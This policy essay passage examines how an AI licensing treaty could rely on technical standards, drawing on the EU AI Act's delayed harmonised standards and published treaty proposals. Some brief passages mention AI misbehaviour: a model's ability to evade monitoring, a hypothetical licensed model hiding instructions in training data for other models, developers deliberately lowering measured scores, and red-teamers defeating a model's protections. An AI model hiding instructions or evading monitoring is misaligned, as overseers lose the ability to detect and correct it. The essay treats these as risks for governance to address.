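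Kaplan's company competes with OpenAI and would be subject to any common limit, so he is not a neutral critic. But an independent estimate supports his point about later training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If a treaty required a licence below a certain perplexity, the best models just above that threshold would, at that rate, gain about as much in two years as the frontier gains in one. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models, particularly if a limit gave them a new reason to concentrate on later training.

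The companies' figures are also not comparable yet. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared, as Faisal notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). Standards bodies are good at solving this sort of problem. A committee could specify the kinds of text to use and require results per character instead of per token, because companies divide text into tokens differently. The text itself would have to stay secret, as test questions do. These measures would not stop a developer from deliberately worsening its score in the way Kaplan describes.

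Kaplan proposes tracking three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what a licence should test, but they are harder to measure, and METR's trouble with Anthropic's early-warning threshold concerned the speed-up of AI research.

Another approach is to limit the compute that companies use to make models more capable, whatever the stage of training. Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition of this work in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want the definition to be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on how it applies, and hard for a company to avoid by relabelling its work. They accept that the boundaries are too fuzzy to classify every activity correctly, and would rather count some harmless work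 as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. In a treaty, that choice would make the limit harder to evade, but some safety research would count towards it.

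## What happened when the EU AI Act relied on standards

The EU AI Act is legislation, not a treaty, but it binds 27 states and leaves most of its technical detail to standards written by private bodies. Those standards did not exist when legislators adopted the Act in 2024. By December 2026 only one of them had legal effect, and legislators had postponed the duties that the rest were supposed to explain.

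### From a broad requirement to a presumption

The Act's most detailed duties fall on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety feature in a lift. Under Article 15, such a system must reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act does not give a figure for any of them. To turn the phrase into something an engineer can test, the EU uses a procedure that it has long applied to ordinary products:

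1. The European Commission sends CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, a request that lists the subjects, the required content and a deadline. They can refuse it.
2. JTC 21, their joint AI committee, writes the drafts. Commission officials attend as observers.
3. National standards bodies comment and vote.
4. The Commission checks whether the finished standard matches the Act. An annex shows which clause of the standard covers which legal requirement.
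5. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
6. Under Article 40, authorities must then presume that a system following the standard meets the requirements that the standard covers.

Under this presumption of conformity, a public authority that doubts a system has to prove that it does not meet the requirements, as the European Commission explains in its guidance. The citation is also a dated reference, which means it covers only a specific edition, such as EN 18286:2026. A later edition has no legal effect until the Commission has assessed and cited it too.

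artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* points out that providers can ignore the standards and work from the legal text. Some manufacturers have less freedom to do this. Certain EU product laws let a company assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the company must also have applied standards, or a substitute from the Commission, that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for such systems. Until those exist, it has to pay an outside assessor.

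### The Commission's substitute for a missing standard

Article 41 lets the Commission write the missing rules itself, as "common specifications", if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, ignore parts of the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a standard. A provider that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal them once it cites a standard on the same subject.

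A further condition is that no suitable standard is cited or likely to be cited "within a reasonable period". CEN and CENELEC kept forecasting delivery within about a year, so the Commission may have doubted that it could meet this condition. The Commission would also have needed enough engineers to write the specifications. In July 2026, legislators were still listing common specifications among the late documents.

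If a standard turns out to be inadequate after it is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

### Two missed deadlines

The main dates come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025); the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which its researchers updated in October 2026; and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act.

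| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards on ten subjects by April 2025 |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force, with most high-risk duties due to start on 2 August 2026 |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report significant delays |
| April 2025 | The first deadline passes |
| 23 June 2025 | The Commission sends a new request, with a deadline of 31 August 2025 |
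| 31 August 2025 | The second deadline passes |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, postpone the high-risk duties |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first standard, EN 18286 |

The second deadline was unrealistic. In April 2025, CEN and CENELEC had already told Euronews that the work would continue into 2026. Under the June request, they had less than ten weeks to finish the standards and two months to submit an updated work plan, so the plan could arrive about a week before the standards were due.

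CEN and CENELEC explained the delay in slides for national officials, which the Council of the European Union circulated as *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). They said that the subject was complex and new, that consensus took time, and that many of the experts who joined the committee had never written a standard. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, adds that the Commission had asked for standards on subjects where no state of the art existed, and that earlier EU standards were also late.

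In 2024 the committee declined to write its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, citing "the specificities of the European context", according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality-management standard because its goals and definitions did not match the Act's. Under the 2025 request, the committee could use an international standard only if it was compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and duties.

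In autumn 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. Besides using small drafting groups and allowing the committee to skip a final vote, they stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the request, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports. If the committee skipped the vote, it would deal with comments from the public enquiry in the standard's next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A standard could therefore gain legal effect before objections to it were answered. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought the measures could undermine consensus.

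### Moving the start date

Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act High-Risk Rules Timeline Fractures* describes a delay that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The high-risk duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that enough standards or guidance were available, with a final date in case it never did. Parliament and the Council dropped this condition and set fixed dates. High-risk uses that the Act lists individually, such as recruitment, now come under the rules on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. AI in products that already need safety approval follows on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

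The European Union's amending regulation cites late standards as one reason for the change, along with member states' delay in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

The postponement also increases the number of systems that escape the duties. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the new date, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the duties until it changes the design significantly. The same regulation also gives the standards bodies more work, because the Commission must now request documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and older product laws together. These documents are supposed to build on the AI standards that the committee has yet to finish.

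### What exists and what is still missing

EN 18286 sets requirements for the management system a provider uses to keep its AI systems within the law. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July 2026. Its citation took effect on 14 October, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records.

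| Subject of the request | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286, cited in October |
| Risk management | Draft prEN 18228; German public enquiry ended on 11 November |
| Record-keeping (logging) | Draft prEN 18229-1; enquiry stage began on 28 May |
| Cybersecurity | Draft prEN 18282; enquiry stage began on 7 May |
| Datasets, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, conformity assessment | In development |

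According to their catalogue entries, the logging draft (CEN, *prEN 18229-1*, 2026) reached the enquiry stage more than 15 months late, and the cybersecurity draft (CEN, *prEN 18282*, 2026) about eight months late. The committee has produced other documents. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18, including a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but only EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with the Act.

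The risk management draft matters most for licensing. The Act requires providers to reduce risks to an acceptable level. According to *AI Risk Management*, from Germany's national standards body DIN, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The Commission had asked for objectively verifiable criteria "where applicable". A provider that follows the finished standard could therefore benefit from the presumption of conformity while applying a limit that it chose itself. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same gap, although the European draft at least concerns risks to other people rather than to the company.

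### A code of practice for general-purpose models

Frontier models come under a different part of the Act. Articles 53 and 55 set duties for developers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. Developers can rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. That could take a long time, because the Commission had not requested one by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline.

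Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the code. ICAEW's *European Commission unveils AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that more than 1,400 companies, academics, civil society groups and others contributed. The work took about a year, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that leaves out a chapter cannot use the code to help prove compliance on that subject, so xAI had to find other evidence on transparency and copyright.

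The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs it must write a framework for managing such risks and assess at least four of them: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The developer defines levels of risk in advance, mostly by what the model can do, and decides before release whether the risk is acceptable. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too. The developer must also protect the model's weights against theft, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, and report serious incidents quickly, within five days for a major security breach.

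The chapter therefore covers all six subjects on which a licensing regulator would want evidence, which no ISO or IEC standard does. But it lets developers set their own risk levels, as the draft standard would. The chapter can also be hard to interpret. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on just one of the chapter's ten commitments. That commitment requires developers to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk and to give the people concerned enough money, staff, information and computing power. The report includes a detailed checklist because it considers the division of responsibilities particularly in need of clarification.

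Signing the code does not give a presumption of conformity. In their July 2026 amendments, Parliament and the Council said such codes have "limited legal effect" and removed the Commission's power to approve them by a formal legal act. The Commission still has to publish its view of whether a code is adequate. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office could enforce them for new models a year later. It has to wait until August 2027 for models already on the market, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

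### Who or what caused the delay

One explanation is that the EU let the drafters control its timetable in practice, although the high-risk duties were legally due to start in August 2026 with or without standards. CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines without a penalty, and legislators then decided that enforcing the duties without standards would cost companies too much. Businesses on the committee had little to lose from delay, because each extra month was another month without the duties. There is no evidence that anyone stalled on purpose, and the emergency measures suggest the opposite. However, outsiders would find it hard to detect stalling because of the confidentiality that led the European Ombudsman to ask for more transparency in November.

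Another explanation is that the requirements themselves were the problem. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. The amendments left the main requirements largely unchanged, so the committee faces the same task as before.

The order in which the standards progressed gives this view some support. Work on the risk management standard began in April 2024, according to its German record. The committee approved the project for EN 18286, the quality management standard, around September 2024, yet EN 18286 was finished by July 2026, when the risk management standard had only reached the enquiry stage. Quality management is a familiar subject that mostly concerns procedures, while risk management involves deciding how much harm is acceptable. The Act leaves that question open,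 and engineers have no special authority to answer it.

Vague requirements do not necessarily slow drafting if the drafters may leave some of them for others to define. The drafters of the code of practice took about a year to deal with less familiar dangers than those the standards cover. But they could let developers set the hardest limits, and following the code gave nobody a presumption of conformity.

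Much of the delay also came from the original timetable. The first request allowed 23 months for all ten subjects, while ISO usually needs about three years for one standard. For about the first year, the committee worked from a bill that legislators had not yet given final approval. EN 18286 took less than two years once the committee had approved the project, which is faster than ISO's usual pace. With a more realistic schedule, the standards would have looked less late, but the committee still would not have known how much risk is acceptable.

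### What a treaty would lack

The EU handled the delay through institutions that an AI treaty would not have by default. The Commission requested the standards, set the deadlines, attended the meetings and judged the results. It could also have written substitutes. The standards were still late, so Parliament and the Council postponed the start date for 27 countries, about eight months after the Commission proposed doing so. A treaty that fixed the start date in its main text would need a ratified amendment to move that date.

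Treaty parties could give some of these jobs to a committee of their own officials. The most important is the check before citation, because it lets a public authority reject a weak standard before it has any legal effect. Writing substitutes would be harder, since even the Commission, with its permanent staff, had not done it by the time legislators postponed the duties.

The EU also has a court whose rulings on the meaning of a harmonised standard apply in every member state. Suppose Arcadia and Ruritania have no common court, and Standard F requires "sufficient" testing during training. Arcadia's regulator might demand a test every week while Ruritania's accepts a single test, and both readings could stand for years.

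The presumption of conformity is a poor fit for licensing. It suits products that authorities can inspect and recall after sale, whereas a frontier licence is meant to prevent harm before it happens. If a regulator had to grant a licence unless it could disprove the developer's case, it would bear the burden of proof when it knew least about the model. The treaty could make compliance with Standard F necessary for a licence but not sufficient.

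A licensing duty would also change who suffers from a late standard. Under the AI Act, companies could sell high-risk systems while the committee worked. If developers needed a licence to train a frontier model, and regulators could not grant one until Standard F existed, developers would want the committee to finish quickly. They would have just as much reason to want an easy standard, so Standard F might be ready on time but test very little.

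## How AI treaty proposals use standards, with a sample clause

Most published proposals for AI treaties would create new institutions, or give new powers to existing ones, to do the jobs the Commission does in the EU. These institutions would usually write the licensing criteria too. None of the main proposals makes a named ISO or IEC standard a condition for a licence.

### Who would write the criteria

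*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the fullest plan for a licensing duty. It proposes an International AI Organization that would write minimum standards with national regulators and companies, then certify states that meet them. In one version, a certified state would have to license frontier models, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed companies, so a developer without a licence would struggle to find enough computing power.

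The organisation would check whether a state has a licensing law and enforces it. Certified states would refuse imports containing AI from uncertified states, and could stop selling chips to those states. In a stronger version, a state would lose its certificate if it failed to apply these trade bans. Trager and colleagues borrow much of this from aviation. China, for example, has written ICAO's minimum standards for foreign aircrew licences into its own law.

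Scholefield and colleagues would have a network of government AI safety institutes set the compute threshold and decide how to calculate it. The institutes would also audit each model above the threshold several times during development, with access to the model's inner workings. If they found the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to pause the project. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management. Unlike several other proposals, this one does not exempt a joint international laboratory from its limits.

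An institute may lack the security clearance to test models from another country, so the institutes would often have to accept each other's results. That would be a weak point if Ruritania's institute were as lax as its regulator.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that nobody should build AI far more capable than humans. Its website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Somewhat smaller runs need approval from a new International Superintelligence Agency, so the agency, rather than the state, in effect licenses them. If the agency has not replied within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, but the agency can extend this period as often as it likes.

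### Who could change them

Trager and colleagues want the organisation they propose to revise its standards regularly, and want states to have laws that can keep up with the revisions. They do not specify how the organisation would vote or whether a state could object. Scholefield and colleagues let the institutes revise the threshold but include no rule for settling disagreements between institutes.

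*A Tentative Draft* is much more specific. The agency's secretariat proposes changes to technical definitions and inspection methods, and an executive council of 15 states decides whether to adopt them. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat but no veto. If the council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of members present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could change the training threshold for every party. In an emergency, the agency's director-general can change the threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

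Changing the treaty's articles is far harder. Under *Article XIV*, every party must accept an amendment, but if the council recommends it, the amendment passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. A single state can therefore block an amendment, though it might have no vote on a new definition.

The article requires a formal amendment to change the treaty's purpose, but a new definition can matter just as much. For instance, the council could widen the categories of AI research that the treaty bans. A parliament that had ratified the treaty to stop huge training runs might then find it had also agreed to ban a new field of computer science.

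### Loosening the limits

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when the parties should relax a limit on training compute. Finke surveyed earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. Many set out how a state can leave, but none specifies what would show that the treaty had achieved its purpose.

Finke recommends that a new organisation spend up to five years working out the conditions for raising the limit. These would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe disruption of society and AI that escapes human control. The parties would then have to agree to the conditions, so the organisation could not relax the limit alone. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet whatever conditions the parties choose, regardless of their purpose.

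The plan has a serious weakness. The agreement ends after five years unless the parties agree on conditions or on a two-year extension, so a state that wanted the limit gone could reject every proposal until the agreement expired. The paper also recommends no procedure for lowering the limit, although Finke accepts that better data and algorithms would keep making models under the limit more capable.

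| Proposal | Who sets the criteria | How they change | What a state can do about a change it dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A new organisation, with regulators and companies | Regular revision; voting rules left open | Ignore it and risk losing certification |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A network of safety institutes | The institutes revise them; no voting rule | Left open |
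| *A Tentative Draft* | The treaty text at first, then the agency | Majority of the executive council | Vote against it, if it has a council seat |
| Finke | The treaty text; a new organisation proposes when to relax it | The parties must agree | Withhold agreement, or withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice |

### Standards in the Council of Europe's convention

The AI convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature lets its parties choose their own criteria. Article 11, on privacy, mentions "standards," but these are probably legal ones. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), a commentary on the convention, gives the EU's data protection regulation and an earlier European convention as examples.

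Article 12 is closer to the subject, although it does not mention standards. It calls on parties to promote reliable AI systems, perhaps through requirements on quality and security. According to the commentary, technical standards could help people in different countries judge whether a system is trustworthy, but standards bodies must work transparently, include a wide range of people and encourage consistency with human rights law. These would be sensible conditions for a licensing treaty, but the convention does not contain them.

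Standards may still affect compliance through the EU, which ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU will apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, so European harmonised standards will help determine how it carries out its treaty duties once the convention is in force. If Japan or Canada ratifies, it will have had no vote on those standards.

The convention's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so the parties could in principle add a protocol on licensing. The protocol would have to depart from the convention's exclusion of most research and development, and probably from its exemption for national security.

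### The case for each source

Supporters of using outside bodies cite their expertise and speed. Trager and colleagues note that most of the people able to write AI standards work for a few private organisations, so any new body would need their help. They also think private bodies tend to act faster than governments, and give the example of ICANN, the non-profit that manages the internet's domain names, which was set up without a treaty. But governments that want more influence over ICANN often question its legitimacy. Trager and colleagues also call industry capture of standards bodies an "ever-present concern".

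A treaty body can act in an emergency, and its inspectors see what developers are doing. It may also be easier to trust with secrets. Setting a good compute threshold requires knowing how efficient the newest algorithms are, which companies and governments would rather hide. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose director can receive intelligence in private briefings. A government could also recommend a standard without giving its technical reasons, though Trager and colleagues expect such advice to persuade fewer people.

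The difficulty is deciding who controls the treaty body. Powerful states may refuse to join if other members can outvote them, but without that power, weaker states may distrust the body. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues think a similar rule might work for AI.

Supporters of fixed text can point to arms control. The notes to *A Tentative Draft* cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which named the ships each country had to scrap, and the 1991 START treaty, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each. Each party knew what it had accepted, and other governments could count its ships or warheads. But dangerous capabilities are harder to define than ships and warheads. And even with clear limits, several parties to the naval treaty broke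 its spirit or its terms, as Finke recounts, and Japan eventually ended it.

A treaty can draw on all three sources for different parts of a licence. Scholefield and colleagues report a similar idea from Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, who favour a framework convention whose duties vary in specificity with political will and technical certainty.

### A sample clause

The following article is an illustration, not a quotation from any treaty or proposal. It assumes that the treaty defines "covered model" elsewhere and has a small secretariat.

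> 1. *Minimum.* Each party shall forbid anyone to train or release a covered model without a licence from its regulator. The regulator shall license training only if the developer undertakes to test the model, during and after training, for its ability to (a) help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons; (b) carry out cyberattacks; or (c) escape human control; and for any other danger listed in Part 1 of the Annex. It shall license release only if the developer shows that the model stays within the limits in Part 1. A party may require more.
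>
> 2. *Annex.* Part 1 sets limits and lists further dangers. Part 2 lists standards for testing, each by number and edition. The parties decide the contents of both parts by a two-thirds vote, except as paragraphs 4 and 5 provide. Developers must follow the listed standards, but doing so does not entitle them to a licence.
>
> 3. *Standards bodies.* The parties may list a standard only if the body that wrote it admits any country's standards body on equal terms, publishes its drafts, discloses its experts' employers and clients, and reviews the standard every year.
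>
> 4. *New editions.* The secretariat shall send each new edition of a listed standard to the parties. The new edition replaces the listed one after 90 days unless a third of the parties object within the first 60. Each party shall then apply it within six months, or within 18 months if it needs new legislation.
>
> 5. *No automatic weakening.* If three parties declare within those 60 days that a new edition removes or relaxes a test, it replaces the listed one only if two thirds of the parties vote for it. A listed edition stays in force until the parties replace it under this article, even if its publisher withdraws it.
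>
> 6. *Fallback.* Where no listed standard covers a danger, the developer shall propose a test and prove to the regulator that it is adequate. The regulator shall send the reasons for its decision to the other parties. Within six months, the secretariat shall issue an interim test, which applies until the parties list a standard.
>
> 7. *Emergency suspension.* If licensed models present a serious danger that no test in the listed standards detects, the head of the secretariat may require the parties to suspend the affected licences for 30 days. A majority of the parties may extend the suspension.
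>
> 8. *Access.* Anyone may read the listed standards and interim tests online free of charge, and the parties shall compensate the standards body. Test questions may stay secret if publishing them would be dangerous or spoil the test.

| Paragraph | Precedent | What the clause changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimum | The law of the sea's minimum for flag states; Article 22 of the Council of Europe's convention, which lets parties give wider protection | Names the dangers in the treaty |
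| 2. Annex | Dated citations in the EU's Official Journal; the anti-doping convention's annexed list | Gives no presumption of conformity |
| 3. Standards bodies | The WTO committee's six principles; the yearly anti-doping list | Adds disclosure of employers and clients |
| 4. New editions | MARPOL's one-third threshold; the anti-doping convention's 90 days | Allows time for legislation |
| 5. No automatic weakening | Finke's rule that the parties must agree before a limit loosens | Applies it to test methods, and keeps the old text if they disagree |
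| 6. Fallback | Common specifications under the EU AI Act; provisional measures under the SPS Agreement | Puts the burden of proof on the developer |
| 7. Emergency suspension | The director-general's 30-day powers in *A Tentative Draft* | Suspends licences instead of changing thresholds |
| 8. Access | The EU Court of Justice's cigarette ruling of 2026 | Makes the parties pay |

Paragraphs 5 and 7 have the weakest support, since they adapt proposals that no government has adopted.

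ISO's current practice would not meet paragraph 3's conditions on disclosure and yearly review, and neither ISO nor IEC has a standard for dangerous capabilities. Part 2 of the Annex might therefore be empty when the treaty took effect, in which case every regulator would start with the fallback in paragraph 6.

### A stricter edition

Suppose the publisher of Standard F has changed its rules to satisfy paragraph 3, and the treaty's 20 parties have listed edition 1. On 1 March 2030 the secretariat sends them edition 2, which adds tests at intervals during training. Five parties object by the deadline of 30 April. Seven objections are needed to block the edition, so it enters the Annex on 30 May.

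Arcadia can apply the new tests immediately. Ruritania needs a new law, so it has until 30 November 2031, and its developer can keep training models under edition 1 until then. The slowest party could therefore take 21 months, which is little or no faster than in shipping, but some parliaments would miss a shorter deadline.

Seven objections could also be easy to collect. Each party gets one vote, so a powerful state could press smaller states to object on its behalf, as the United States did with tariff threats in the dispute over shipping emissions.

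A powerful state that failed to block the edition could also leave the treaty. Finke's four-month notice period is meant for extraordinary events, such as a country outside the agreement catching up, but a government might claim that an expensive new test qualifies. It would then be out of the treaty before the six-month deadline for applying edition 2.

The clause also lacks a rule for models that already have a licence, such as an exemption from the tests during training.

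### A weaker edition backed by industry

Three years later, engineers from several developers persuade the working group to leave four supposedly outdated tests out of edition 3. Arcadia and two allies declare that the new edition relaxes the standard, which forces a vote. Eleven parties support edition 3 and nine oppose it. Adoption requires fourteen votes, so edition 2 stays in force and Ruritania must keep requiring every test in that edition.

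This works only if somebody notices the change. A committee can keep every test and still make the standard easier to pass, for example by giving testers less time. Finke describes a study in which well-motivated testers spent 3,000 hours in total trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system. None of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A model could therefore pass a standard that specified a small group of testers, even if a larger group would quickly defeat its protections. At least three governments would need engineers who could spot such a detail within 60 days.

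Paragraph 5 can also block good changes. Three parties could force a vote even when a better test replaces several crude ones, and a party that abstained would in effect vote against the change. The treaty could let the parties adopt only parts of an edition, but those parts may be designed to work together.

Edition 2 could also become less effective while it remains in use, because its questions may leak or developers may train models to pass them. The standards body would have little reason to repair an edition it had replaced. Meanwhile, the companies that lost the vote would know that they needed to win over three more governments to reach the required fourteen votes.

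### A danger that no standard covers

In 2034, researchers in Arcadia discover that a licensed model hides instructions in the training data it writes for other companies' models. Nobody had thought to test for this. The head of the secretariat requires the parties to suspend the model's licence for 30 days, and eleven of them then vote to extend the suspension.

The parties now have to decide whether hiding instructions counts as an "ability to escape human control". If it does, paragraph 1 already covers it and the fallback applies. Otherwise they must add it to Part 1 of the Annex, which takes fourteen votes. Until then, a regulator could refuse a licence for another model with the same ability, but the treaty would not require it to.

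The fallback is little use if nobody knows how to test for the danger. The developer could not prove that its proposed test was adequate, so a strict regulator would have to refuse every licence. Ruritania's regulator might accept a weak test, and the other parties could read its reasons but could not overrule it. The secretariat's interim test should end this difference between regulators after six months, but it could be late, as the European Commission's common specifications were.

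The suspension might not be enforceable in every country. After the methyl bromide case, an American court would probably not enforce it unless Congress had given the regulator power to carry out such decisions. The head of the secretariat might also wait too long for better evidence, knowing that a false alarm could cost a company billions of dollars.

In this example the researchers published their discovery. If the developer's own staff had found the problem, the company might have kept it quiet. To prevent this, *A Tentative Draft* would require states to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, offer them asylum and treat any contract that forbids whistleblowing as void. The sample clause has neither whistleblower protection nor a duty to report incidents, so the secretariat might learn of the danger only after it had caused harm.
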